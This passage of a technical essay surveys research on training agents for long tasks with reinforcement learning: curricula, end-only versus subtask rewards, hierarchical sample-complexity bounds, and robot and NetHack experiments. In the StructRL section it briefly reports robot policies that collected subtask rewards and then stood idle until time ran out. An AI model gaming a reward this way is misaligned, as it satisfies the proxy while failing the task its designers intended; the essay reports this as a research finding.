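Motwani and colleagues tested their theory on the chained school problems from the first section. In one chain, the model works out a babysitter's pay, then how much more money a buyer needs for a wallet that costs ten times that pay, and then uses that amount as the number of pages in a letter. The model sees all the questions at once and is rewarded only for the last answer. In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each problem and trained for 200 updates at each chain length from one to five. The three baselines below used as much training compute as the full curriculum.

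| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Equal mix of lengths 1 to 5 | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum was the only method that improved accuracy at every length, and each stage prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7%, even though it hadn't trained on any chains of that length.

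The untrained model solved 35% of two-problem chains, compared with the 69% expected if errors were independent. In the theory's terms, this puts σ₂ at about 0.51. The curriculum raised σ₂ to 0.79 while p barely changed, which supports the idea that chains require a skill that single problems don't teach. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers built the chains, since inserting one answer into the next question can produce awkward numbers.

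The same figures can also support splitting. Suppose a simple program gave the untrained model one question at a time, each in a fresh context with the previous answer filled in. The model would have nothing to keep track of. If σ measures only that skill and errors are independent, the model would solve 39% of five-problem chains without training, four times what the curriculum achieved. The experiment did not test this prediction, because it compared only models that solved the whole chain in one context. The prediction also assumes that the questions are already separated, which the requirements of a software project usually aren't.

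The theory fits some of the other results less well. According to the theory, training on five-problem chains failed because successes were too rare, but a success rate of 3.6% isn't vanishingly low. If all the chains were equally hard, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one success. The theory also predicts that training on an equal mix of lengths should work about H times more slowly than a curriculum, because only one update in H falls on the length that the agent is ready to learn. In the experiment, the model did far worse on chains after training on the mix than it did with no training.

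Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, are more optimistic about mixing task lengths. They analyse a small transformer that already performs each single step correctly and has to learn which instruction to apply when. Beyond a critical length, the gradient from final answers alone is exponentially small. Mixing lengths avoids this problem if each length is no more than a modest multiple of the one before, and the model then learns shorter problems before longer ones without a schedule. With large gaps between lengths, reward stays near zero for a long time and then suddenly jumps. They saw the same two patterns when they trained a model to multiply numbers with more and more digits.

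If this holds for agents, a flat curriculum needs few intermediate lengths, since doubling the length seven times takes it from 20 pieces to more than 2,000. But lengths one to five already form a smooth mixture by this standard, so the theory of Huang and colleagues doesn't explain why the mixture of arithmetic chains failed. The three baselines come from one small model with 200 problems per length, so I would not read much into any one baseline's failure. The curriculum's success is better established, because two other models also improved.

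Using fewer long training problems, which are expensive to produce, and more short ones can increase the compute needed. In a further experiment, Motwani and colleagues kept the number of problems fixed but replaced some of the long chains with short ones. Accuracy on four-problem chains stayed close to that of the even curriculum (15.0% to 16.1%, against 16.6%), but training took 24% to 32% more tokens.

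### Information per token

Another argument about length concerns how much information training provides per token. In the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Pretraining provides perhaps 3 bits of new information per token for most of its course. A pass/fail attempt provides at most one bit in total, which is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and at most a millionth if it is a million tokens long.

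Splitting the reward would stop this decline, because a subtask of fixed length yields up to one bit however long the project is. In this section's opening example, a 50-step attempt with a 0.5% success rate yields about 0.047 bits, while a 10-step attempt with a 35% success rate yields about 0.93 bits, which is about 100 times as much per step. The advantage shrinks as the agent improves. Once the agent completes the 10-step subtask 99.5% of the time, each attempt again yields only about 0.047 bits. Ord raises this problem for training on short tasks that the model already does well, and for cases that need reliability above 99%.

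Ord also notes that the comparison has limits, since partial credit could supply more than one bit and some bits are more useful than others. Learning whether a project works is always useful, while much of what pretraining teaches is trivia. Bits from subtask rewards may also differ in usefulness, since passing the test for piece 3 may reveal little about whether piece 15 will fit.

In a companion essay from October 2025, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising a score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model think for longer achieves the same rise with about 100 times as much test-time compute. Ord suggests that the poor return on reinforcement learning fits its low information content.

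A constant inefficiency can't explain a shallow slope, because it changes the constant factor and not the exponent. If every gain takes 10,000 times as much compute as it would in pretraining, the curve of score against compute moves to the right on a logarithmic scale, but the ratio between the compute needed to score 20% and 80% stays the same. The slope changes only if the inefficiency gets worse during training, as it does when attempts get longer. Suppose the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number already made. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

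The information argument therefore implies that the number of tokens needed for training grows as a power of task length H, not exponentially, provided that a curriculum keeps success rates near one half. The number would grow in proportion to H if a long task took no more bits to learn than a short one, and as H² if the bits needed also grew in proportion to H. In either case, subtask rewards would remove one power of H, the same reduction as in the batch-size model when steps need separate skills.

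### Whether rewards have to come step by step

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under one condition, learning from a single score at the end is not inherently much harder than learning from a reward at every step. If it were, splitting the reward would be essential on long tasks. The method takes a fixed set of past attempts, each with only a total score, and fits a model that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the totals. Any algorithm designed for step rewards can then use these estimates. For a task of H steps, this requires at most about H³ times as many attempts as learning from true step rewards. The method works because different attempts pass through the same states. When many attempts share a state but differ before or after it, comparing their totals shows which part made the difference.

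The theorem requires coverage, meaning that past attempts must reach the states and take the actions that a good agent would, and not too much less often than it would. A perfect agent always reaches the correct final state of a 50-step task, while the 90%-reliable agent reaches it 0.5% of the time. The ratio between these rates is 194, and it grows exponentially with task length. The theorem is therefore compatible with the exponential growth in attempts that Motwani and colleagues derive. That growth is part of the coverage term, and labelling every step of the same old attempts wouldn't remove it. Step rewards help in their model because the agent keeps making new attempts, which get further as it improves at the early steps.

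Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to agents that gather their own attempts. They again find that the number of attempts needed grows as H³ under a coverage condition. Other work gives bounds that barely depend on the horizon, under stronger assumptions. Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct a two-step task that requires exponentially more attempts with end-only scores than with step scores. The difficulty comes from a complicated scoring rule, not from length. Their general algorithm searches over every candidate explanation of the rewards seen so far, which is impractical for a large model. The theorem therefore shows that end-only rewards can be enough, but not that GRPO and its relatives learn from them efficiently.

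Coverage is especially hard to achieve with language models because a model's state is normally the entire text so far, and two long attempts almost never share it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage then has to hold for whole attempts, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially again. Starting each piece with a fresh context could help. If the agent always begins piece 12 from saved files and a page of notes, many different histories lead to nearly the same starting point, and the algorithm can compare what happened next. Splitting the context would then reduce both the number of attempts and the cost of each one, as long as the files and notes contain everything about pieces 1 to 11 that later work depends on.

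## Proven bounds for hierarchical reinforcement learning

The estimates in the previous section come mostly from models of particular tasks, but theorists have also proved bounds that hold for every task meeting certain conditions. These are bounds on sample complexity, the number of attempts a learner needs to find a policy of a stated quality. In the most relevant results, the agent needs fewer attempts because it reuses what it learns in one part of a task in other parts, not because the parts are short.

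### Options and semi-Markov processes

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. An option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999, lets the agent select a series of actions with a single choice. It consists of the states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In the invoicing project, the option "write the tax rules" could start once the database tables exist, and stop when its tests pass or its time runs out.

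With options, the higher level's problem is a semi-Markov decision process, in which one decision can last a single step or hundreds. A task of 2,000 actions can therefore become a sequence of 20 decisions. The higher level receives only the state in which each option ended, how long the option took and how much reward it collected.

Learning both levels at once is difficult because the options keep changing while the higher level learns which ones to choose. An option that failed early in training may work well later, so early experience can mislead the higher level.

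### A bound for learning both levels together

Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) proved a bound for this case in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*. Their example is a grid of rooms with a goal in one of them. The subtasks are to leave the current room by a particular door or to reach the goal inside it. An action taken at a given position has the same effect in every room.

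The algorithm keeps one record of what each action does at each position, pooled across all rooms and subtasks. After every attempt, it recomputes the best policy for each subtask, uses the record to predict where that policy would end, and plans a route through the rooms. It treats uncertain routes optimistically so that it explores them, and stops when the uncertainty about the whole route is small enough. The higher level has almost nothing to learn, because the record of single steps already determines what each subtask's policy will do.

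Suppose there are R rooms with S positions each and A possible actions. An attempt consists of D subtasks of m steps each, so the horizon is H = D × m. The table gives the number of attempts needed to come within ε of the best achievable reward, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Reward | Flat learner | Hierarchical learner |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per attempt | R·S·A·D²m²/ε² | S·A·D²m²/ε² |
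| Up to 1 at every step | R·S·A·D⁴m⁴/ε² | S·A·D⁴m⁶/ε² |

The top row fits a project with a single pass/fail score, provided each subtask's reward is also at most 1. Its two bounds differ only by the factor R. Both contain D²m², which equals H², so for a fixed number of rooms the hierarchy doesn't change the exponent of H.

When the agent can earn rewards at every step, the hierarchy's bound grows with the sixth power of the subtask horizon m. A subtask's reward can then be as large as m, so a given uncertainty about single steps can create up to m times as much uncertainty about where the subtask ends. Correcting for this takes m² times as many attempts. The hierarchy therefore has the smaller bound only if the number of rooms, R, is greater than m². With 100 rooms and 10-step subtasks, the two bounds are equal.

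Learning one subtask alone takes S·A·m²/ε² attempts in the pass/fail case, so the hierarchy needs D² times as many attempts because it has to combine subtasks. As in the previous section, the error allowed per subtask shrinks as subtasks are added, in this case to about ε/D. When outcomes are random, dividing the error by D takes about D² times as many observations. Counted in steps, the factor is D³, because an attempt at the whole task is D times as long as an attempt at one subtask.

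The experiments suggest that this bound is too pessimistic. On grids of up to 18 × 18 rooms, the number of attempts the hierarchical learner needed before stopping grew in proportion to D, not D². Total steps would then grow roughly as D², which is still faster than linearly. The flat learner became too slow to run at 11 × 11 rooms. The hierarchical learner's advantage was smaller on small grids. With four rooms the flat learner did about as well, and with 9 to 16 rooms it took at most about twice as long to find a good policy, while the bounds differ by a factor of 9 to 16.

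### When a good score on a subtask isn't enough

The theorem has two conditions, which apply to any policy that scores only slightly worse than a subtask's best policy on the subtask's own reward. The policy must end in nearly the same states as the best policy, with nearly the same probabilities, and it must collect nearly as much of the whole task's reward. For example, if the best policy scores 1 and the agent's policy scores 0.95, the difference in where the two policies end can come from at most 5% of the agent's attempts.

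Jonsson and colleagues give an example that breaks the first condition. A room has two exits, worth 1 and 0.99. An agent that always takes the second exit gets 99% of the maximum score but never leaves by the correct exit. Something similar would happen in the invoicing project if a database without a column that piece 14 needs could get nearly full marks on the tests for piece 1.

Software also breaks the condition because two quite different programs can pass all of a piece's tests and so receive the same score, whereas the condition requires equally good policies to end in the same states. The condition can hold only if the differences between the programs don't affect later pieces, so that both programs count as one state. In every example known to satisfy the conditions, the best policy for each subtask always ends in one particular state. The conditions are sufficient, but Jonsson and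 colleagues leave open whether weaker ones would be too.

### Reusable rooms and new ones

Longer tasks usually involve more distinct situations, so R tends to grow with D. In a square grid, the longest route crosses about 2√R rooms, so R is proportional to D². The next table shows the pass/fail bounds for larger and larger grids of fixed-size rooms, as multiples of the hierarchical learner's bound for 100 identical rooms.

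| Rooms (R) | Subtasks per attempt (D) | Flat learner | Hierarchy, identical rooms | Hierarchy, every room different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 400 | 40 | 1,600 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

With identical rooms, the number of attempts grows as D⁴ for the flat learner and D² for the hierarchical learner. The length of an attempt is proportional to D, so the total number of steps grows as D⁵ and D³ respectively, and the hierarchy lowers the exponent by two. In a corridor, where the number of rooms is proportional to D, it would lower the exponent by one.

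If every room has a different layout, the learner can't pool its experience across rooms. The theorem still applies if the description of each position includes its room, but S then becomes R × S and the hierarchical bound equals the flat one. Similarly, Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal proved a lower bound in 2023 that, as Jonsson and colleagues explain, rises in proportion to the number of subtasks when the subtasks don't share their dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state).

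Most projects have some repetition. If the rooms come in k kinds, the saving is R/k. An invoicing system of 200 pieces that are variations on 10 kinds would allow a 20-fold saving, and one of 2,000 pieces with the same 10 kinds would allow a 200-fold saving. But if one piece in every 20 is a new kind, the saving stays at 20-fold however large the system becomes. In that case, splitting lowers the constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. Even the repeated pieces fit the theorem only if earlier choices don't change how they work. In the invoicing system, a choice of database columns can affect every page that uses them.

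*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) analyses tasks in which the same small decision process recurs many times. It bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost during training compared with always following the best policy. The bound uses the number of states in one recurring part instead of the number in the whole task. It applies to the average regret over the tasks the learner considers possible beforehand, so it doesn't guarantee a result on any particular task.

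The same argument applies across tasks. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that must be able to reach any of N locations on a ring, with each location treated as a separate task. A flat method spreads information about the goal one location further at each iteration, so it needs about N iterations per task and N² in all. It must also store N² values, one for each location in each task.

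The hierarchy has a subgoal every log N locations, then subgoals among those subgoals, and so on. Each policy covers only the short distance to the next subgoal, and many journeys use the same policies. Both the iterations and the storage fall to about N log N. For 1,024 locations and base-2 logarithms, that is about 12,500 iterations instead of about a million.

The flat method needs only about 1,024 iterations for a single journey, so by this count the hierarchy helps only when the agent needs about a dozen or more destinations. Saxe and colleagues point out that the advantage exists only across many tasks. Their calculation also covers only the computation needed to plan in a known environment and leaves out the attempts needed to learn an unknown one.

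### Savings from making fewer decisions

Other proofs concern a different benefit, that the higher level makes fewer decisions when each option lasts many steps, even if no two parts of the task are alike. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023) proved in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms* that when the options already work, the bound on regret falls as their average duration rises.

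Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024) tightened this result in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*. Their bound on regret over K attempts is proportional to H√(S·O·K·d), where O is the number of options, d is the average number of options used per attempt, and S now counts every state in the task. The bound for a good flat algorithm has A·H in place of O·d. The bound on the number of attempts needed to reach a given average loss is therefore smaller with options by a factor of AH/(Od). If options last m steps on average, d is H/m, so this factor is mA/O.

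If there are as many options as actions and each option lasts 100 steps, the hierarchy needs a hundredth as many attempts at every task length. Fixed-length subtasks therefore reduce the number of attempts by a constant factor here. The exponent would fall only if the options got longer as the task did, and this result excludes the training needed to learn longer options.

Learning the options as well brings further costs. The 2023 paper analyses a method that learns each option separately before learning how to choose among them. Its regret grows as K^(2/3), compared with √K for a flat algorithm, so with enough attempts the flat algorithm wins. The 2024 method alternates, holding the options fixed while the higher level learns and then holding the higher level fixed while the options improve. Each phase is twice as long as the one before. This brings regret back to √K, and the paper compares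 it with the lowest worst-case regret that any flat algorithm could achieve:

C₁√(Od/(AH)) + C₂√(O(m/H)³)

The hierarchy is better when the ratio is below 1. Suppose for now that C₁ and C₂ are both 1, there are 10 actions, and each option lasts 100 steps. With 10 reusable options, the hierarchy needs about 55 times fewer attempts on a task of 20 subtasks and about 98 times fewer on a task of 200. As the number of subtasks grows, the reduction approaches the same 100-fold limit as before.

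If every subtask needs a new option, so that O = D, the saving is about 27-fold with 20 subtasks and 5-fold with 200, and it is gone by 2,000. The saving shrinks because the higher level must learn to choose from more options. An orchestrator that could already identify the few sensible subtasks at each point would avoid much of this learning.

C₁ and C₂ may be far from 1. They measure how much more often an optimal policy reaches some states than the training policies do. This is essentially the coverage requirement from the previous section, and such ratios can grow exponentially with task length. Drappo and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove these coefficients, so their bound doesn't show that a hierarchy avoids exponential growth.

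### Flat learners that barely depend on the horizon

The savings that Jonsson and colleagues prove also depend on the flat algorithm they chose for comparison. It is relatively simple, and its bound grows as H² in the pass/fail case. Other flat algorithms have bounds that depend much less on the horizon.

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts must grow as a power of H even when the number of states and actions stays constant. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) reports that later work refuted this, and proves that the number need not grow with H at all. The result requires the total reward of an attempt to be at most 1. A long attempt in a small environment visits the same states repeatedly, so it supplies more data than a short one.

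In exchange, the bound is roughly (S·A)^S attempts, with an unknown constant in the exponent. Even if that constant is 1, the bound for a single room with 9 positions and 5 actions is more than 10¹⁴ attempts. Li and colleagues also describe a more practical algorithm by Zhang and others, which needs about S·A/ε² + S²·A/ε attempts, multiplied by a power of log H. At high enough accuracy, the first term dominates, and for 100 rooms and 200 steps this flat bound is about 400 times lower than the hierarchical bound, ignoring logarithms and constants. The hierarchical bound is higher because it still contains H².

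This comparison probably understates what a hierarchy can do. A hierarchical algorithm that used the same statistical techniques might also lose most of its dependence on H while keeping the saving of R from identical rooms, but no work cited here proves this. The theorem shows only that one hierarchical algorithm has a better guarantee than its own flat counterpart, not that hierarchical learning beats flat learning in general.

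Horizon-free bounds limit the number of attempts, but each attempt still takes H steps. In the terms of the first section, N stays constant while c grows with H, so the cost of flat training grows at least linearly with H even in this best case.

### What a hierarchy can rule out

The bounds for hierarchies also guarantee something different from the flat ones. Suppose a robot can leave a room by a near door, 3 steps away, or a far door, 6 steps away. The goal is 20 steps beyond the near door and 10 beyond the far one. A subtask that rewards leaving quickly teaches the robot to use the near door, which takes 23 steps in total, while the far door would take 16.

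In 2000, Thomas Dietterich distinguished two standards of optimality in his work on MAXQ, a hierarchical method. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask is solved as well as possible by its own standard, given the solutions to the subtasks below it. It is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of any policy that the hierarchy can express. In the example, using the near door is recursively optimal and using the far door is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich chose recursive optimality for MAXQ because a subtask solved without regard to its surroundings is easier to reuse. This reuse makes hierarchies efficient, but ignoring a subtask's surroundings also leads to bad handoffs.

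Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best flat one, because the hierarchy can exclude better plans. For example, if the agent must finish each piece of the invoicing system before starting the next, it cannot develop the tables and the web pages together.

Jonsson and colleagues measure success against the best route through the subtasks, with each solved optimally for its own reward, and they acknowledge that this is usually not the best policy overall. Their grid avoids the two-door problem by making each door a separate subtask, so the higher level can choose between them. Both Drappo papers avoid the problem by assuming that the best policy for an option is also best for the whole task. This is reasonable for their taxi example, since the best way to drive between two points is the same whatever the passenger does next, but much less reasonable for database design.

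All of these analyses also assume that the task has already been divided into subtasks. In the grid, the learner is told which positions in different rooms correspond and what reward each subtask has. In the Drappo papers, it has to learn how to carry out each option but already knows where the option can start and stop. None of the bounds include the effort of finding a good division, which Klissarov and colleagues warn about.

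### From tables to language models

These results are "tabular", meaning the learner keeps separate statistics for each state. Such bounds can't give useful numbers for a language model, because each distinct text counts as a separate state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens.

The larger difficulty is that a language model trained on whole projects uses the same weights to write every piece, so it can reuse what it learns without any hierarchy. The flat learner in the grid, by contrast, has to discover separately in every room that walls block movement. The language model may therefore already get much of the saving that the theorem attributes to splitting. Pretraining narrows the gap between flat and hierarchical training further, since the model knows how to write a database query before reinforcement learning begins.

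The two conditions are more informative for language-model agents than the bounds are. A developer could collect many solutions that pass the tests for piece 3 and measure how often an agent can build piece 15 on each one. If the results varied widely among solutions with the same score, the subtask reward would be missing something that later work depends on, and more training on piece 3 alone wouldn't fix it. Measuring how much a hierarchy helps a learner that already generalizes requires experiments, such as those by Nachum and colleagues with neural networks controlling simulated robots.

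## Controlled experiments in simulated robots and games

Neural networks that control simulated robots and game characters take fairly little compute to train, so researchers can change one part of the training at a time and see the effect of each change.

### Exploration or hierarchy?

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated four-legged robot on four tasks, including walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor and pushing a block aside to reach a target. In their best hierarchical method, a higher-level network chooses a nearby position every 10 steps, and a lower-level network moves the robot's joints to get there. Over 10 million training steps, the hierarchical agents performed well, while agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

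One explanation is that the higher level makes only a tenth as many decisions, which effectively shortens the task. To test this, the group varied how many steps each high-level action covered during learning, without changing how the robot gathered its experience. On two of the tasks, success depended on using more than one step, but showed no clear trend as the number rose further. If the shorter chain of decisions were the main benefit, longer actions should have kept helping.

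Another experiment separated learning from exploration. The group trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical agent, taking 70% of the shadow agent's training data from its own experience and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. The shadow agent also learned from the rewards of three steps at a time instead of one (n-step returns). It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor. A flat network could therefore learn these tasks once another agent had found the way to the target.

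Hierarchical agents explore better because a robot that heads for a nearby position travels farther than one that moves its joints at random, which mostly stays where it is. The group then gave flat agents a similar advantage. One method switched at random between an agent that pursued the reward and one that pursued random positions. Another trained five flat agents and regularly picked one at random to take control. Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks.

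Better exploration reduces N, the number of attempts, so the hierarchy did reduce training. But flat agents could get most of that reduction without a higher level that assigns subtasks. The experiments cover one robot, two-level hierarchies and one task at a time, so they don't test the reuse across tasks that some of the proofs rely on. Exploration may also matter less for language models, which already try sensible actions before reinforcement learning begins.

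### Errors that accumulate along a task

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) removed exploration from the problem by training agents "offline", on recorded behaviour, without letting them act. The group recorded scripted robots doing random things, such as moving cubes around, for up to a billion steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. They then tested whether the agents could reach specified goals in four hard tasks: arranging eight cubes, solving puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

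The flat methods often stopped improving well short of success. On the 20-button puzzle, the SAC+BC method succeeded 17% of the time after training on a million recorded steps, 19% on 100 million and 16% on a billion. All four standard flat methods scored zero on the cubes, however much data they were trained on. They learned well with only two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the recordings were good enough. Making the network 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, didn't solve the problem. Neither did transformers, different learning rates, larger batches or five times as much training, though some of these helped in the maze.

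Park and colleagues attribute much of the failure to temporal-difference learning, which SAC+BC and one of the other three standard flat methods use. The network learns to estimate the value of each action, for example from the number of steps left to the goal. For each recorded step, the training target is the reward for that step plus the network's own estimate of what follows. Any error in that estimate carries into the target and then into the targets for earlier steps, a problem called bias accumulation. With n-step returns, the target uses n recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, so an error is passed back only 1/n as many times.

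The group isolated this effect with a task called combination-lock, which has H states in a line and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The training data covered the whole lock, so the agent didn't have to explore. The group trained networks with 1-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, using 5 million updates for each network.

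The 1-step network's success rate fell faster than the 64-step network's as the lock got longer. It fitted its immediate targets about as well, but its estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. Suppose every link adds an error of 0.1 steps in the same direction. At the start of a 4,096-state lock, the estimate would be off by about 410 steps with 1-step targets and about 6 with 64-step targets. Near the start, a wrong action sets the agent back only a step or two, so even modest errors can hide which action is correct.

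Both networks learned a flat policy, so subtasks did not cause this improvement. But the 64-step network needed different data. Half of its recorded segments consisted of 64 correct actions in a row, which random play would produce about once in 18 quintillion tries. The results don't include the amount of work needed to obtain such data, which could be very large for an agent that learns from its own attempts.

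GRPO, the method described in the first section, avoids bias accumulation because it compares the scores of whole attempts and doesn't estimate the value of intermediate states. Language-model agents trained with it still have trouble when successes are rare, but bias accumulation isn't an additional reason to split their tasks.

### Value horizon and policy horizon

Park and colleagues distinguish two horizons that a method can shorten. The value horizon is the number of links that value estimates must pass through. The policy horizon is the distance from the agent's current state to the goal its policy must aim for. Even with perfect value estimates, a flat policy must learn which movement to make now to reach a goal hundreds of steps away. In a hierarchical policy, a higher level picks a state to reach in the next 25 or 50 steps, and a lower level picks the movements.

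The group's method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. Its higher level learns from the recordings to propose plausible subgoals. It generates 32 and picks the one with the highest value according to n-step estimates. The lower level imitates the recorded movements that led to such subgoals. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses value estimates to choose among possible movements. The table gives success rates after training on 100 million recorded steps.

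| Method | Horizon shortened | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | Neither | 0% | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | Value | 0% | 71% | 21% | 91% |
| Flat imitation | Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Hierarchical imitation | Policy | 26% | 6% | 4% | 27% |
| SHARSA | Both | 36% | 96% | 64% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 22% | 94% | 72% | 68% |

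In the maze, a flat policy with n-step returns was the best method in the table, beating both versions of SHARSA. On the cubes, every flat method failed, while even simple imitation with a hierarchy had some success. Shortening both horizons improved results on the puzzles. Whether a hierarchy helps beyond shortening the value horizon therefore depends on the task.

Park and colleagues describe SHARSA, counting both versions, as the only method with non-trivial results on all four tasks, though no method mastered all four. SHARSA's 36% on the cubes came from three of the five test goals, and it almost never reached the other two. With a billion recorded steps, its score on the cubes fell to 21%, although double SHARSA reached 98% on the 20-button puzzle.

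Also, two levels reduce the accumulation of errors but do not eliminate it. If every subgoal is 50 steps away, the chain of estimates has H/50 links, so it still grows in proportion to H. The paper leaves open how to extend the method in a simple way beyond two levels to tasks of any length.

### Twenty billion steps of NetHack

Henaff, Fujimoto and Rabbat (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, tested whether a hierarchy still helps when agents get far more experience of their own. They trained agents for 20 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game that requires exploration, combat and careful use of supplies. Their hierarchical agent, SOL, had two options, one rewarded for increasing the game score and the other for regaining health. A controller, rewarded only for the score, chose which option to run and for how long, up to 128 steps.

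For each of three game characters, SOL's score kept rising throughout training and ended well above those of two flat agents. One flat agent was rewarded only for score, and the other was also rewarded for health but did no better. Henaff and colleagues suggest that a constant reward for health discourages an agent from fighting and exploring. SOL could instead switch between an aggressive option and a cautious one.

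Smaller tests separated the effect of the hierarchy from the effect of its subtask rewards. In one, the agent had to fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple to heal, which takes dozens of steps and earns no points. The flat agents stopped improving at about five kills, and so did a hierarchical agent whose options received only the score reward. SOL kept improving, so in this game the agent needed both the hierarchy and the subtask rewards.

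In contrast, flat agents solved all the standard mazes the group tried, given enough training. The group then designed a harder maze in which the agent must first move away from the goal to reach it. SOL succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other agents never did. But SOL's options included one for moving in each direction, so its designers had already given it a good way around the wall. How much a hierarchy seems to help depends heavily on the chosen task and on how much the designers already know about solving it.

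Training at this scale also took considerable engineering. Graphics chips are efficient when they run the same calculation for many attempts at once, but different attempts in a hierarchical batch may be running different options with different rewards. Many earlier systems therefore processed one attempt at a time. SOL uses a single network for the controller and all the options, with an extra input to indicate which one is active, and calculates all their rewards together.

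SOL trains 25 to 240 times faster than the three earlier hierarchical systems tested. It is still somewhat slower than a comparable flat agent, so the agents in the NetHack comparison took the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation.

### How finely to cut a task

In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) split only the reward by subtask and kept a single flat policy. They trained models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, using 16 simulated kitchen tasks of 800 to 2,900 steps. Before training, a language model divided each task into subtasks. The simulator then checked when the robot completed each subtask and gave a reward if the earlier subtasks it depended on were done. For example, closing a lunchbox brought no reward until the food was inside.

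The group then varied the average number of rewarded subtasks per task from 0 to 52 and trained a separate policy for each of the eight settings. The table shows success rates for five of those settings, with tasks grouped by length.

| Rewarded subtasks | 800–1,000 steps | 1,000–1,400 steps | 1,400–2,900 steps | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% | 45.9% |
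| 5 | 65.5% | 62.0% | 37.3% | 50.4% |
| 14 | 61.9% | 56.2% | 29.9% | 44.1% |
| 52 | 54.0% | 45.0% | 26.9% | 37.6% |

Increasing the number of subtask rewards from zero to five raised success by about half on the longest tasks but by only 9% on the shortest. Increasing it from five to 52 then lowered success by 28% on the longest tasks, 27% on the middle group and 18% on the shortest. With 52 rewards, success was still slightly higher than with none on the longest tasks, but lower on the other two groups. Differences of a point or two mean little, since repeated evaluations of the policy with no subtask rewards averaged 42.1% instead of 40.2%.

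Dividing tasks very finely caused two problems. First, subtask rewards can add up to more than the reward for finishing. Completing a whole task gave a reward of 2.0, while each subtask gave about 0.3 if the robot matched the pace of human demonstrations. At that rate, the rewards total 1.5 for five subtasks and 15.6 for 52. Yin and colleagues found that some policies collected their subtask rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. When they capped the total subtask reward in the 14-subtask setting, the success rate rose from 44.1% to 47.7%.

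Finer checks also tend to reward actions that come too early to show real progress. At the finest setting, the robot earned rewards just for moving its gripper closer to an object. To test this effect alone, the group kept the same five subtasks but moved nearly all the checks earlier in the same movements. The success rate fell from 50.4% to 47.4%.

Dividing the tasks well required outside knowledge. At the default average of 2.4 subtasks per task, success on the longest tasks was 37.6% when Claude Opus 4.8 chose the subtasks and 31.2% when a much weaker model did. The method also used demonstrations to estimate how long each subtask should take. Replacing those estimates with equal shares of the total time lowered overall success from 49.2% to 43.1%.

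The training also transferred poorly to new combinations of skills. Reinforcement learning raised success on 16 long tasks that the robot hadn't trained on from 3.5% to only 4.8%. The theoretical savings from reusing subtasks depend on this kind of transfer, but the experiment didn't test reuse directly, because it trained one flat policy with split rewards rather than separate skills.

### An advantage that grows with length

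Yin and colleagues trained two robot models. With one, their method's lead over the best competing method grew from 2.7 percentage points on the shortest kitchen tasks to 7.0 on the longest. With the other, the lead barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.6. Even a clear increase wouldn't show that splitting lowers the scaling exponent, because all the methods had the same number of attempts at every length.

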